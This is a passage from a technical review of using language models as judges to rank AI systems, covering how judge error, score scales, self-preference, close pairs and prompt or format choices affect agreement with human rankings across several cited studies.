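Han and Kim found a similar pattern. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two judges closest to the voters, picked the human winner in 95% of repeated samples for 22 of 23 pairs of systems. Reaching the same reliability took 50 or more human votes for eight of those pairs. By the formula, these judges should have needed many more verdicts than people did. The other three judges did not reach it for 6, 8 and 16 of the pairs, with up to 100 verdicts per pair.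 A larger sample may correct some of these failures, but in some cases the judge's win rate was on the wrong side of 50%.

So uneven error is harmless, or even helpful, if it runs in favour of the better system. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, work out when it is certain to be harmless. For a single judge that gives one of two scores, the order survives whatever the true win rates are only if three things hold for each pair of neighbours in the true ranking:

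- *e*₀ is at least as high for the better system as for the worse one.
- *e*₁ is no higher for the better system.
- The judge picks the better system when people prefer it more often than it picks the worse system when people don't.

Vossler and colleagues add a small condition for cases where the rates are equal. AlpacaFarm's bounds for GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B fit the requirement on *e*₀. When the requirements fail, the ranking can still be correct for particular systems that are far enough apart, but it is not guaranteed.

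### Two score levels and three

Vossler and colleagues also ask what we can learn from a judge's scores when there are no human scores to compare them with. They assume unlimited questions, so that sampling noise disappears and only the judge's unknown error remains. Their first result covers two-level scores, such as acceptable or unacceptable. If a judge has the same error rates for every system, and is more likely to give the low score to a bad answer than to a good one, then its scores rank the systems correctly, even if the error rates are unknown. The proof uses the straight line from the error-rate formula. The result also applies to wins and losses against a fixed reference, because these are two-level scores.

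With three or more levels, the guarantee disappears. Suppose that a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems as 1 (bad), 2 (middling) or 3 (good):

| System | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| B | 45 | 0 | 55 | 2.1 |

If the judge is accurate, A is better. But the judge may score bad and good answers correctly and give 30% of middling answers a 3, whichever system wrote them. In that case, all of A's answers were middling, its true mean is 2.0, and B is better, with a mean of 2.1. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and in both the judge treats the systems alike. More scores from the same judge can't show which explanation is true.

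With two score levels, the judge's errors can only shift the scores or shrink the distance between bad and good, so the gaps between systems all shrink in the same proportion. With three levels, errors can also move the middle score. The lenient judge gives a middling answer 2.3 on average, which is closer to the top than to the bottom, so a system with many middling answers gains on one whose answers are sometimes good and sometimes bad. The order would have survived if the average judged scores for the three kinds of answer had stayed equally spaced.

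Vossler and colleagues prove that such a pair of systems exists under each of their assumptions about constant error, and that adding judges does not remove the problem. A reversal is less likely when the systems differ greatly. If one gets mostly 1s and the other mostly 3s, no plausible judge would reverse their order. Pairwise comparison has the same weakness when both people and the judge can declare a tie, because win, tie and loss make three levels.

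### A judge that favours itself

When a judge is also one of the systems being ranked, it may well have different error rates for its own answers than for other systems' answers. Two-level scores can still recover the true order if there are at least two judges and four systems, and if each judge's error rates are the same for all systems other than itself. The method ignores each judge's scores for itself and uses two systems that are not judges as fixed points.

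In this invented example, J, K, R and S are all contestants, and J and K are also judges. J is lenient (*e*₀ = 40%, *e*₁ = 10%) and K is strict (*e*₀ = 10%, *e*₁ = 50%).

| System | Truly acceptable answers | Accepted by J | Accepted by K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 55% | ignored | 32% |
| K | 50% | 65% | ignored |
| R | 40% | 60% | 26% |
| S | 60% | 70% | 34% |

K's raw figure of 65% is far higher than J's 32%, but only because K had the lenient judge. Relative to the fixed points, K is (65 − 60)/(70 − 60) = 0.50 of the way from R to S, and J is (32 − 26)/(34 − 26) = 0.75 of the way, so J is correctly ranked ahead. Subtracting removes each judge's *e*₀ and dividing removes its slope, so neither has to be known.

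The condition allows a judge to favour itself, but not other models from the same developer or any other particular system. For this reason, Vossler and colleagues excluded each judge's scores for its whole model family in their experiments.

### How robust the rankings were on five datasets

No judge treats every system in exactly the same way, so it matters how much a ranking depends on assuming that it does. Vossler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the judges' scores, first assuming the same error for every system and then allowing larger and larger differences between systems. They recorded how much the estimated ranking changed. At the most extreme setting, these differences were expected to contribute about 90% of the result.

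The researchers deliberately used two modest models as judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. For the summaries, they instead used existing scores from older models. The last column below gives the Spearman correlation between the reference ranking and a plain average of the judges' scores.

| Dataset | Task | Score levels | Correlation with the constant-error ranking | Correlation with the reference ranking |
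| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 2 | above 0.95 | 0.922 |
| MTBench | conversations | 5 | above 0.95 | 0.943 |
| SummEval | news summaries | 5 | above 0.95 | 0.885 |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | 3 | down to 0.86 | 0.767 |
| MMLU Pro | professional knowledge | 2 | down to 0.77 | 0.884 |

Three of the five rankings were robust. The number of score levels doesn't predict which ones. MMLU Pro has only two levels and its ranking was the most sensitive, while MTBench and SummEval have five and their rankings hardly changed. Vossler and colleagues say their theorems formally support the common belief that judges do better with two levels, but in these data how far apart the systems were seems to have mattered more. The systems fell into clear tiers on MTBench, but clustered so closely on Omni-MATH that a small change in the judge's assumed behaviour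 reordered them.

A robust ranking is also not necessarily correct. The MMLU Pro ranking was very sensitive to the assumption but as accurate as the SummEval ranking. Sensitivity shows how much a ranking depends on an unverified assumption, which may be true.

GPQA and MMLU Pro have answer keys, and for Omni-MATH the judges rescored the answers with a reference solution. Only MTBench and SummEval used human scores as the reference, so the evidence about human preference comes from those two datasets. Both were robust, but one covers only a few systems.

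Ordinary error bars do little to show that a ranking is sensitive, because they measure only the noise from a limited number of questions. Intervals from bootstrapping, a standard method that resamples the questions, should have contained a system's true rank 95% of the time, but did so only 47% of the time on MMLU Pro and 37% on Omni-MATH. Intervals from the model that allowed for uneven error contained the true rank 100% and 74% of the time, respectively.

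In a final test on GPQA, the researchers added artificial self-preference to the data. When a judge marked a model from its own family wrong or abstained, they changed the score to correct with a probability of 0.8. Only five of the ranked models belonged to the judges' families, but the correlation of the plain average with the true ranking fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The statistical model reached 0.70 without an adjustment for self-preference and 0.81 with one. It had reached 0.92 on the unbiased data, so the adjustment recovered only about half of the loss, although Vossler and colleagues call the adjusted result comparable to the unbiased one.

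## How far apart the methods must be

Ranking agreement depends on the systems being ranked as well as on the judge. Systems that are easy to place, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B in AlpacaFarm, raise the correlation even if the judge can't order the systems in between.

### How easy systems raise the correlation

The effect follows from the formula for Spearman's rho, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). If we add a system that people and the judge both rank last, its own *d* is zero and no other system changes rank, so Σ*d*² stays the same. But the denominator grows roughly with the cube of *n*, so the same mistakes lower rho less. Kendall's tau rises too, because the new system forms a pair with every other system and the judge orders all of those pairs correctly.

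In AlpacaFarm, rho rose from 0.943 for the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained to 0.976 for all ten systems, even though the judges made more mistakes. Σ*d*² increased from 2 to 4, but the denominator grew from 210 to 990.

A judge could rank the six trained models at random and still get a high rho on all ten systems, if it gave GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B the same ranks as the AlpacaFarm judges did. Its rho on the six would average 0, but on all ten systems Σ*d*² would average 42, which gives an average rho of 0.75. For a reader who cares about training methods, the chance baseline on these ten systems is therefore about 0.75.

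### Which methods people could tell apart

A judge can only be clearly right or wrong about two systems if people clearly prefer one of them. AlpacaFarm's human win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points. If we treat them as independent, the gap between two systems has a standard error of √(1.7² + 1.7²) = 2.4 points, and it must exceed about 4.7 points to be significant at the 95% level.

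Only one of the five neighbouring pairs among the six trained models is far enough apart. People put best-of-1,024 ahead of expert iteration by 5.0 points, just over the 4.9 needed for that pair. PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-1,024 is too small. The 3.6-point gap between the two SFT models, the only pair among the six that the judges got wrong, is also too small, so people may have had no real preference between them.

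The independence assumption is probably too strict, since all the systems answered the same 805 instructions. Comparing them instruction by instruction could give a smaller error and might separate another pair. But these standard errors leave out variation from training. A second PPO run on the same verdicts would produce a somewhat different model with its own win rate.

### Close systems on Chatbot Arena

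Gao and colleagues measured how agreement changes when the easy pairs are removed. They took 18 systems that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Vicuna-33B, and used the site's ratings of 30 July 2024 as the human reference. They computed Kendall's tau only on pairs of systems whose ratings differed by less than a set limit, and lowered the limit in steps until about 5% of the pairs remained. They also excluded pairs whose ratings had overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so voters had a clear preference in every remaining pair.

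Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and the AlpacaEval instructions, it fell by 25 points on pairs about 40 rating points apart, roughly the distance between Qwen1.5-72B and an early version of GPT-4. On Chatbot Arena's scale, people pick a system with a 40-point lead in about 56% of votes. In pairwise comparison over all the systems, this judge had a tau of about 0.75, which means it ordered one pair in eight wrongly. A fall of 25 points from there, to about 0.50, would raise that to one pair in four.

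The size of the drop is uncertain at the narrow end. Eighteen systems make 153 pairs, and 5% of those is about eight, so reversing a single pair changes tau by 0.25. The drop also appeared with a second set of instructions, but with the same systems, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

AlpacaFarm's methods are closer together than the pairs in that example. If we convert the human win rates to the Chatbot Arena scale with the Bradley–Terry model, neighbours among the six trained models are 10 to 35 points apart. The conversion is rough because the raters and instructions differed. Gao and colleagues point out that developers often use model judges to compare versions fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, so small gaps are normal in this kind of work.

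### Why close pairs hardly affect the correlation

A judge can be nearly useless on close pairs and still produce a fairly good ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by |Δ|, where Δ is the difference between the logarithms of the two items' strengths. The closer two items are in strength, the less a wrong verdict on them conflicts with the correct ranking.

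They checked this in a simulation where every judge agreed with the human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and the judges differed only in where their errors fell. The ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on pairs that were far apart.

They then had six small models compare real texts that people had already ranked or scored: 200 school reading passages, judged for how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays. Each model saw every pair in both orders. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B kept the same choice after the swap for only 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the farthest quarter. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 72% and 90%. Yet the two models' rankings were about equally good, with rhos of 0.68 and 0.69. Over all twelve combinations of model and text collection, consistency on the farthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the closest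 pairs, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Brocai and Becker conclude that researchers shouldn't reject a judge for being inconsistent on close pairs. That is good advice for anyone sorting 200 texts of very mixed quality. But people comparing similar methods have reason to be cautious, because a high rho over a wide range of quality mostly reflects pairs that are far apart, which they don't need help ranking. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similar top systems. Their evidence comes from school texts, since they knew of no collection of AI answers with a human ranking of the individual answers.

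### What machine translation researchers learned

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem years before model judges became common. They score translations with programs called automatic metrics, which usually compare a translation with one by a human translator. The best known is BLEU, from 2002. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) checks how well these metrics agree with human ratings of the competing translation systems.

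WMT first used Spearman's rho to measure how well metrics agreed with human scores. In 2014 it switched to Pearson's *r*, which correlates the scores themselves, because rho heavily penalised metrics that swapped two nearly equal systems. But a single system far from the rest can dominate Pearson's *r*. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recomputed the 2019 results after dropping systems whose human scores were much further from the median than was typical.

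| Translation direction | Metric | *r*, all systems | *r*, without outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

Two of the 22 English-to-German translation systems were outliers. Without them, the scores from YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text, had no relation to the human ratings. The outliers had also hidden most of the difference between BLEU and YiSi-1, a better metric. In English–Russian, removing the outlier made YiSi-2 look better, because YiSi-2 had given a very high score to a bad system. Removing that system hides a real failure of the metric, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the results without outliers.

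This affects rank correlations less, because a terrible system is only one place below the next worst. They still rise with every easy system added, for the reason given by the formula.

Low correlations among a few close systems can also mislead. In German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. Mathur and colleagues attribute part of the apparent drop in correlation among top systems to such small-sample noise. They therefore looked at decisions on 1,362 pairs of systems across all languages. A BLEU gain of one or two points, the size most published papers reported, matched a real human preference only about half the time.

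The field has since moved towards judging metrics by such decisions. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes WMT's shift from Pearson's *r* to pairwise agreement for ranking systems. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, which *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) defines as the share of system pairs that the metric orders the same way people do. The 2023 task still used both measures, with pairwise accuracy and Pearson's *r* over systems each making up a quarter of the total score.

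Pairwise accuracy is easier to read than a correlation, but systems that are easy to rank still affect it. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one. AlpacaFarm's judges put 43 of 45 pairs in the human order, an accuracy of 96%, and the 17 pairs with GPT-4 or LLaMA 7B count as much as the others. A pair on which people had no clear preference also counts in full.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how clear each preference is. For each pair of systems, it calculates a p-value for one system's lead over the other from the human scores, and another from the metric's scores. The metric's score for that pair is one minus the difference between the two p-values. With a normal approximation, AlpacaFarm's swap of the two SFT models would score 0.22 instead of 0, because the human preference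 was weak. Expert iteration against SFT 10k would score 0.74 instead of 1, because the judges had the order right but showed a clear preference where people did not.

The measure was more stable than plain pairwise accuracy with fewer systems or human ratings, and it separated more metrics from one another. WMT made it the official measure for ranking systems in 2024, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026). *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) used the plain and soft versions, both of which take human ratings as the standard, in its analysis because they were popular.

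### What a judge scores without judging

It also helps to know what a trivial rule would score on the same systems. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) reports such a baseline for search engines. People can't label every document in a large collection for relevance, so researchers commonly treat the unlabeled ones as irrelevant.

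Gienapp and colleagues kept 256 human labels for each search topic, filled in the rest by various methods, and compared the resulting ranking of search systems with the ranking from the full human labels. One method, which labelled every remaining document irrelevant, agreed with the human labels less than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.335 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Its system rankings still had an average rank correlation (rho) of 0.70 with those from the full human labels when the measure was precision (the share of relevant documents) among the top 50 results.

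The 256 human labels per topic stayed in place, which raised the rule's score. On the top ten results, its rho was lower, at 0.52. Model judges reached 0.85 to 0.90 on the top 50, so they did improve on the rule. But a paper that reported a rho of 0.70 for a new judge on this task, without the baseline, would appear to show moderate agreement even though the judge had contributed nothing.

The baseline varies by task. On AlpacaFarm's human verdicts, always choosing the longer answer reached only 0.27, so a high rho there is more convincing.

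### How uncertain a correlation over six systems is

Six systems can be ordered in 720 ways. One matches the human order and five differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order has a 0.8% chance of reaching a rho of 0.94 or more. AlpacaFarm's result on the six trained models is therefore unlikely to be luck.

Ruling out luck still leaves a wide range of possible values for the rank correlation. The standard approximation (Fisher's transformation, adjusted for ranks) gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.99 for the six models and about 0.89 to 0.99 for all ten systems. The approximation is crude with so few systems, and it assumes that they are a random sample of the systems one might want to rank. The interval for ten systems is narrower partly because some of them are easy to rank, so it doesn't mean that we know more about the close pairs.

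Even a perfect judge might not reach a rho of 1, because the human ranking is noisy too. If the published human win rates were exactly right and Dubois and colleagues repeated the human evaluation on 805 new instructions, expert iteration and SFT 10k would still change places about 28% of the time. That swap alone would lower rho to 0.94.

Resampling the verdicts, the usual way to put an interval on such a figure, covers only part of this uncertainty. Han and Kim did this for their nine systems and got an interval of 0.56 to 0.72 for their judges' median tau. Every resample used the same nine systems, so the interval doesn't show how the judges would do on nine others.

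### Reporting decisions on pairs

Han and Kim also report their results in a way that avoids most of these problems. The human votes had a statistically clear winner in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems they compared. For those 23 pairs, they report each judge's coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of the pairs in which the judge also had a clear winner, and precision is the share of those winners that matched the human one.

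Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each gave a statistically significant result on all 23 pairs, and 22 of those results were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 gave one on 17 pairs, of which 15 were correct, so it made only two clear mistakes despite its low tau of 0.667. GPT-6 Luna gave one on 14 pairs, and a user who relied on those results would have drawn the wrong conclusion in 7 of them.

The same analysis works for AlpacaFarm's published win rates. The table shows each trained model's lead over the next one in the human ranking, in win-rate points, with 95% intervals calculated as if the win rates were independent.

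| Pair | Lead with people | Lead with the judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO over best-of-1,024 | 4.4 (−0.5 to 9.3) | 1.8 (−3.1 to 6.7) |
| Best-of-1,024 over expert iteration | 5.0 (0.1 to 9.9) | 3.1 (−1.6 to 7.8) |
| Expert iteration over SFT 10k | 1.4 (−3.3 to 6.1) | 5.2 (0.5 to 9.9) |
| SFT 10k over SFT 52k | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.3) | −2.5 (−7.2 to 2.2) |
| SFT 52k over binary FeedME | 2.8 (−1.9 to 7.5) | 2.6 (−2.1 to 7.3) |

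People and the judges each clearly separate one pair of neighbouring models, but not the same one. The judges do better across all 15 possible pairs of the six models. People clearly separate 11 of these pairs, and the judges reach a clear conclusion on eight of the 11. All eight conclusions agree with people's, although one only just passes the test. That is a precision of 100% and a coverage of 73%.

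A developer can tell from these figures, but not from a rho of 0.94, that people and the judges both prefer PPO to expert iteration, and that it is unclear whether PPO is better than best-of-1,024. If the true leads match those in the table, PPO's lead over best-of-1,024 would reach significance on average at about 990 instructions with people and about 5,900 with the judges.

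## Choosing the judge, the prompts and the scoring format

Two judges can produce very different rankings from the same answers. Han and Kim gave five judge models the same prompt and the same 4,000 pairs of answers. Two of the judges reached a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, and one reached only 0.17. Other researchers found smaller differences between judges, but they used different systems, tasks and human references.

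### Five judges on the same votes

Han and Kim took their pairs from a public release of Chatbot Arena conversations from April to July 2025. They kept single-turn conversations in which the user had picked one of the two answers, so the results don't cover cases where the user declared a tie or disliked both. They then chose nine systems that had often been compared with one another. Ranked by the human votes, these were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Medium, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More than a third of the requests were in a language other than English.

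Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing the prompt, the hypotheses and the analysis before they collected the verdicts used for the results. In line with earlier work, they predicted weak agreement on single verdicts (a median kappa below 0.6) but similar rankings (a median tau above 0.8).

| Judge | Provider | Kappa with votes | Tau | Same result in both answer orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
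| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% |
| Majority of the five | – | 0.27 | 0.78 | – |

The median tau was 0.67, so the prediction about rankings failed. It would also have failed without Luna, since the median of the other four is 0.78. The kappas somewhat understate agreement because the votes include no ties, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. The judges tied on 12% to 22% of the pairs.

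The cheap models Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the voters better than Opus and Sonnet, two larger models from Haiku's developer. Much of the difference comes from Claude Opus 4, which people ranked seventh and both larger judges ranked fourth. That three-place move accounts for at least three of the six pairs that each larger judge reversed. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. A vote records only what a user preferred, so the result doesn't show that the cheap judges were right more often.

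A developer without human votes would have struggled to find the two best judges. Opus gave the same result in both answer orders more often than any other judge, and Haiku came fourth on that check. The check would at least have cast doubt on Luna, which came last.

Luna put 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order, close to the 18 expected from a random ranking. It ran with reasoning turned off, so it did not work through the problem at length before replying, while Opus and Sonnet used a small amount of reasoning. Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused the poor result. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so turning reasoning off doesn't by itself make a judge unreliable, but some models may depend on reasoning more than others.

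The study also departed from its registered plan. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say they dropped it because they did not open the extra hosting account it needed. It's hard to see how this would have favoured one conclusion, but the median of five judges depends on which five are used.

### How the judges leaned

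Han and Kim also compared each judge's scores with the votes, provider by provider. The table gives the difference in win-rate points, so +10 means the judge scored that provider's systems ten points higher than voters did. The columns run roughly from the systems people liked most to those they liked least, and the last row is the plain average of the five judges.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
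| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |
| Average | +6.8 | +2.7 | −12.0 | −12.2 | +4.1 |

By this measure Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own provider, Haiku disfavours its own, and Luna shows no clear preference. But the figures also reflect how consistent each judge is. A judge that shares the voters' preferences but applies them more consistently has more extreme win rates, so it appears to favour the best systems and disfavour the worst. The rows for Flash-Lite and Haiku seem to fit this pattern, since both fall steadily from left to right. Flash-Lite's preference for Google may therefore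 be mostly an exaggeration of the voters' own preferences.

The same explanation can't apply to Opus and Sonnet, because voters ranked the Anthropic systems last. It also can't apply to Luna, which gave 24.5 extra points to the three lowest-ranked systems, easily enough to change a ranking.

The rows also give reason to doubt the two best judges. If they really do favour particular providers, that bias happened to match the human ranking. The same judges might do much worse on a set of systems where people ranked Claude models first.

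Collecting more verdicts does not remove a judge's bias. For four of the five judges, the typical pair of systems needed no more verdicts than human votes. But on the 23 pairs where people preferred one system at least 60% of the time, even up to 100 verdicts per pair did not let Sonnet reliably pick the human winner on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Switching to a judge that better matched people, whether more expensive or cheaper, would have helped more than paying for more verdicts.

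### What a second judge from another provider adds

Developers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the conclusion if it holds. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges on the 23 pairs that had a clear human winner. A conclusion here is a statistically clear winner, and it is repeated when both judges pick the same one.

| Judges | Conclusions reached | Conclusions that matched people |
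| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of conclusions from a single judge matched the human result, compared with 90% of those that a second judge repeated. The whole gain came from Luna, because checking its conclusions with a second judge would have removed six of its seven wrong ones. Checking Haiku's conclusions with Flash-Lite would have gained nothing, because the two judges were wrong about the same pair. Checking them with Luna would have removed 15 of the 23 conclusions and still kept a wrong one.

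A second judge is useful mainly as a warning. If two judges disagree on many pairs, at least one is unsuitable, but you can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Judges that agree may still share a mistake.

On single verdicts, the three cheap judges tend to disagree with people on the same pairs. All three contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the pairs where none of them called a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim interpret this result cautiously because each pair of answers had only one vote. When a user picks the answer that most readers would think worse, every good judge disagrees with that user.

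In a 2026 analysis by the Arena team, twelve judges compared answers from 1,460 English conversations. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. People also disagree with each other, so a single vote is a poor test of a judge's verdict on one comparison. An AlpacaFarm crowdworker matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

### Studies with steadier rankings

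Gera and colleagues ran the largest comparison of judges as rankers. They used 500 challenging user requests from Arena Hard, with answers from 63 systems. Ten language models judged every answer in four formats. Eight reward models, which give each answer a numerical score without a prompt, also judged every answer, for a total of 48 set-ups and about 1.5 million scores. The human reference was a ranking from 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English requests, which covered 59 of the systems.

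The ten best of 18 judge models had taus between 0.78 and 0.83. Qwen2.5-72B came first, and GPT-4o and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters both reached 0.82. This narrow range may understate how much the choice of judge matters, because it leaves out the other eight models and uses, for each judge, the scoring format and the way of combining scores that best matched the human ranking. A developer who has no human ranking cannot make these selections.

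The averages are a fairer guide. Across all the language models, the mean tau was between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the format. A tau of 0.72 means 14% of pairs are in the wrong order, and Han and Kim's median of 0.67 means 17%, so the two studies' typical results are closer than their headline results.

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on a different kind of task, Chinese university exam questions. The judge sees the correct answer and gives a score from 0 to 3. GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the same 1,300 answers from 13 systems. The rankings from any two judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 to 0.90 and a tau of 0.69 to 0.78.

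These figures compare judges with one another, not with people. The rankings are also a little less consistent than the paper's phrase "high ranking consistency" suggests. The 13 systems form 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.69 means that two judges ordered about 12 pairs differently. People also scored some of the answers, but Zhang and colleagues used those scores only to measure agreement on individual answers. GPT-4o's kappa with people was about 0.9, while the other two judges had kappas between 0.40 and 0.50. The judges produced similar rankings even though they differed this much on individual answers, which supports the idea that many errors cancel.

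| | Han and Kim | Gera and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | 9 popular ones | 59 with a human rank | 13 |
| Task | everyday chat in many languages | difficult requests in English | exam questions with a known answer |
| Human reference | votes on the same answers | votes on other requests | none for the ranking |
| Tau | 0.17 to 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.83 for the ten best | 0.69 to 0.78, judge against judge |

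Each of these differences probably matters. A judge that is given the correct answer mostly has to check whether a response matches it, which leaves less room for taste. A ranking of 59 systems includes many pairs that are far apart, which raise tau, while noise in the human reference lowers it. Gera and colleagues had a reference based on 300,000 votes. Han and Kim had about 120 votes for each pair of systems, and 10 of their 33 pairs had no clear human winner. That much noise could make a good judge disagree with the reference on a few pairs, but it can't explain Luna's result, because Haiku and Flash-Lite were compared with the same reference and reversed only two.

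Gera and colleagues also found errors that most judges shared. Many judges ranked Athene-70B first, well above its place in the human ranking. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Replacing one judge with another would leave errors like these in place, and the similarity between the two rankings would be falsely reassuring.

### Single scores or comparisons

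Gera and colleagues tested four formats: a score from 0 to 100, a label from "very bad" to "very good", a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is good, and a comparison with an answer from an early GPT-4. In the yes-or-no format, the score came from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". The average taus were 0.75 for the numerical scores, 0.74 for the labels, 0.71 for the comparison and 0.68 for the yes-or-no question. The numerical scores and labels were significantly better than the other two formats.

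The best format also depended on the judge. In an analysis of variance, which splits the differences in tau among their possible sources, the combination of model and format had almost as large an effect as the model itself. GPT-4o, for example, did best with comparisons, but most judges did not. The success of a format with one judge is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another.

Gao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about comparisons after testing twelve judges on 18 high-ranking systems. The table gives the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena for four of the judges on the Arena Hard instructions.

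| Judge | Single scores, averaged | Two-way comparison of all pairs | Five-point comparison of all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The format made little difference for the two strong judges on these instructions, but the weaker ones did clearly better when choosing between two answers than when scoring one at a time. A five-point comparison, where the judge also indicates whether an answer is much or only slightly better, usually did worse than the plain choice. On the easier AlpacaEval instructions, the loss was large even for GPT-4o, whose correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.66.

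This may explain part of the conflict, because Gera and colleagues used a five-point comparison, the format that did badly for Gao and colleagues. Their result is therefore weak evidence about plain choices. But the two studies' results also differ for single scores. In both, Llama-3.1-70B scored single answers to the Arena Hard instructions and the team turned the scores into win rates, yet its tau was 0.80 in one study and 0.56 in the other. The prompts and the systems differed, and no one has tested which caused the gap.

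A developer with a strong judge can therefore choose the format that takes fewer calls. Comparing all pairs of 18 systems in both orders takes 17 times as many calls as scoring each answer once. A plain comparison with a reference system takes about as few calls as single scores and loses little accuracy with most strong judges. With a weaker judge, plain comparisons are the safer choice. If the judge may not call a tie, they also produce two-level scores, for which Vossler and colleagues could guarantee the order under even error.

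Coarse scales can also produce win rates more extreme than people's. Where people preferred a system in about 80% of its comparisons, the judge Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it in over 90%. Such judges, which Gera and colleagues call decisive, were especially common with the verbal labels. More decisive judges also tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55).

### The wording of the prompt

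There is much less evidence on prompt wording, and most of it suggests that small changes have small effects. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran nine judges on 1,000 items from a natural language inference test, in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Rewording the prompt, reversing the list of options and raising the sampling temperature each changed the accuracy of the judges' majority vote by less than one point.

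Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered their majority accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Bavaresco (2025) also found that such prompts do not reliably improve agreement with people. They cost more because the judge writes more, so there is little reason to use them without testing them first.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers isn't enough either. In a separate test on pairs of chatbot answers, Kohli used a standard prompt that warned against order bias, and all nine judges still favoured the first answer. In Han and Kim's study, swapping the answers changed the result for 11% to 22% of the pairs, depending on the judge. Running each comparison in both orders is more reliable.

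Han and Kim used only one prompt, so their study can't show whether Luna would have judged better with a different one. A different prompt may not have helped much, since most of the disagreement among the thirteen annotators in the AlpacaFarm pool came from the underlying model rather than the prompt.

### Instructions and the way of combining verdicts

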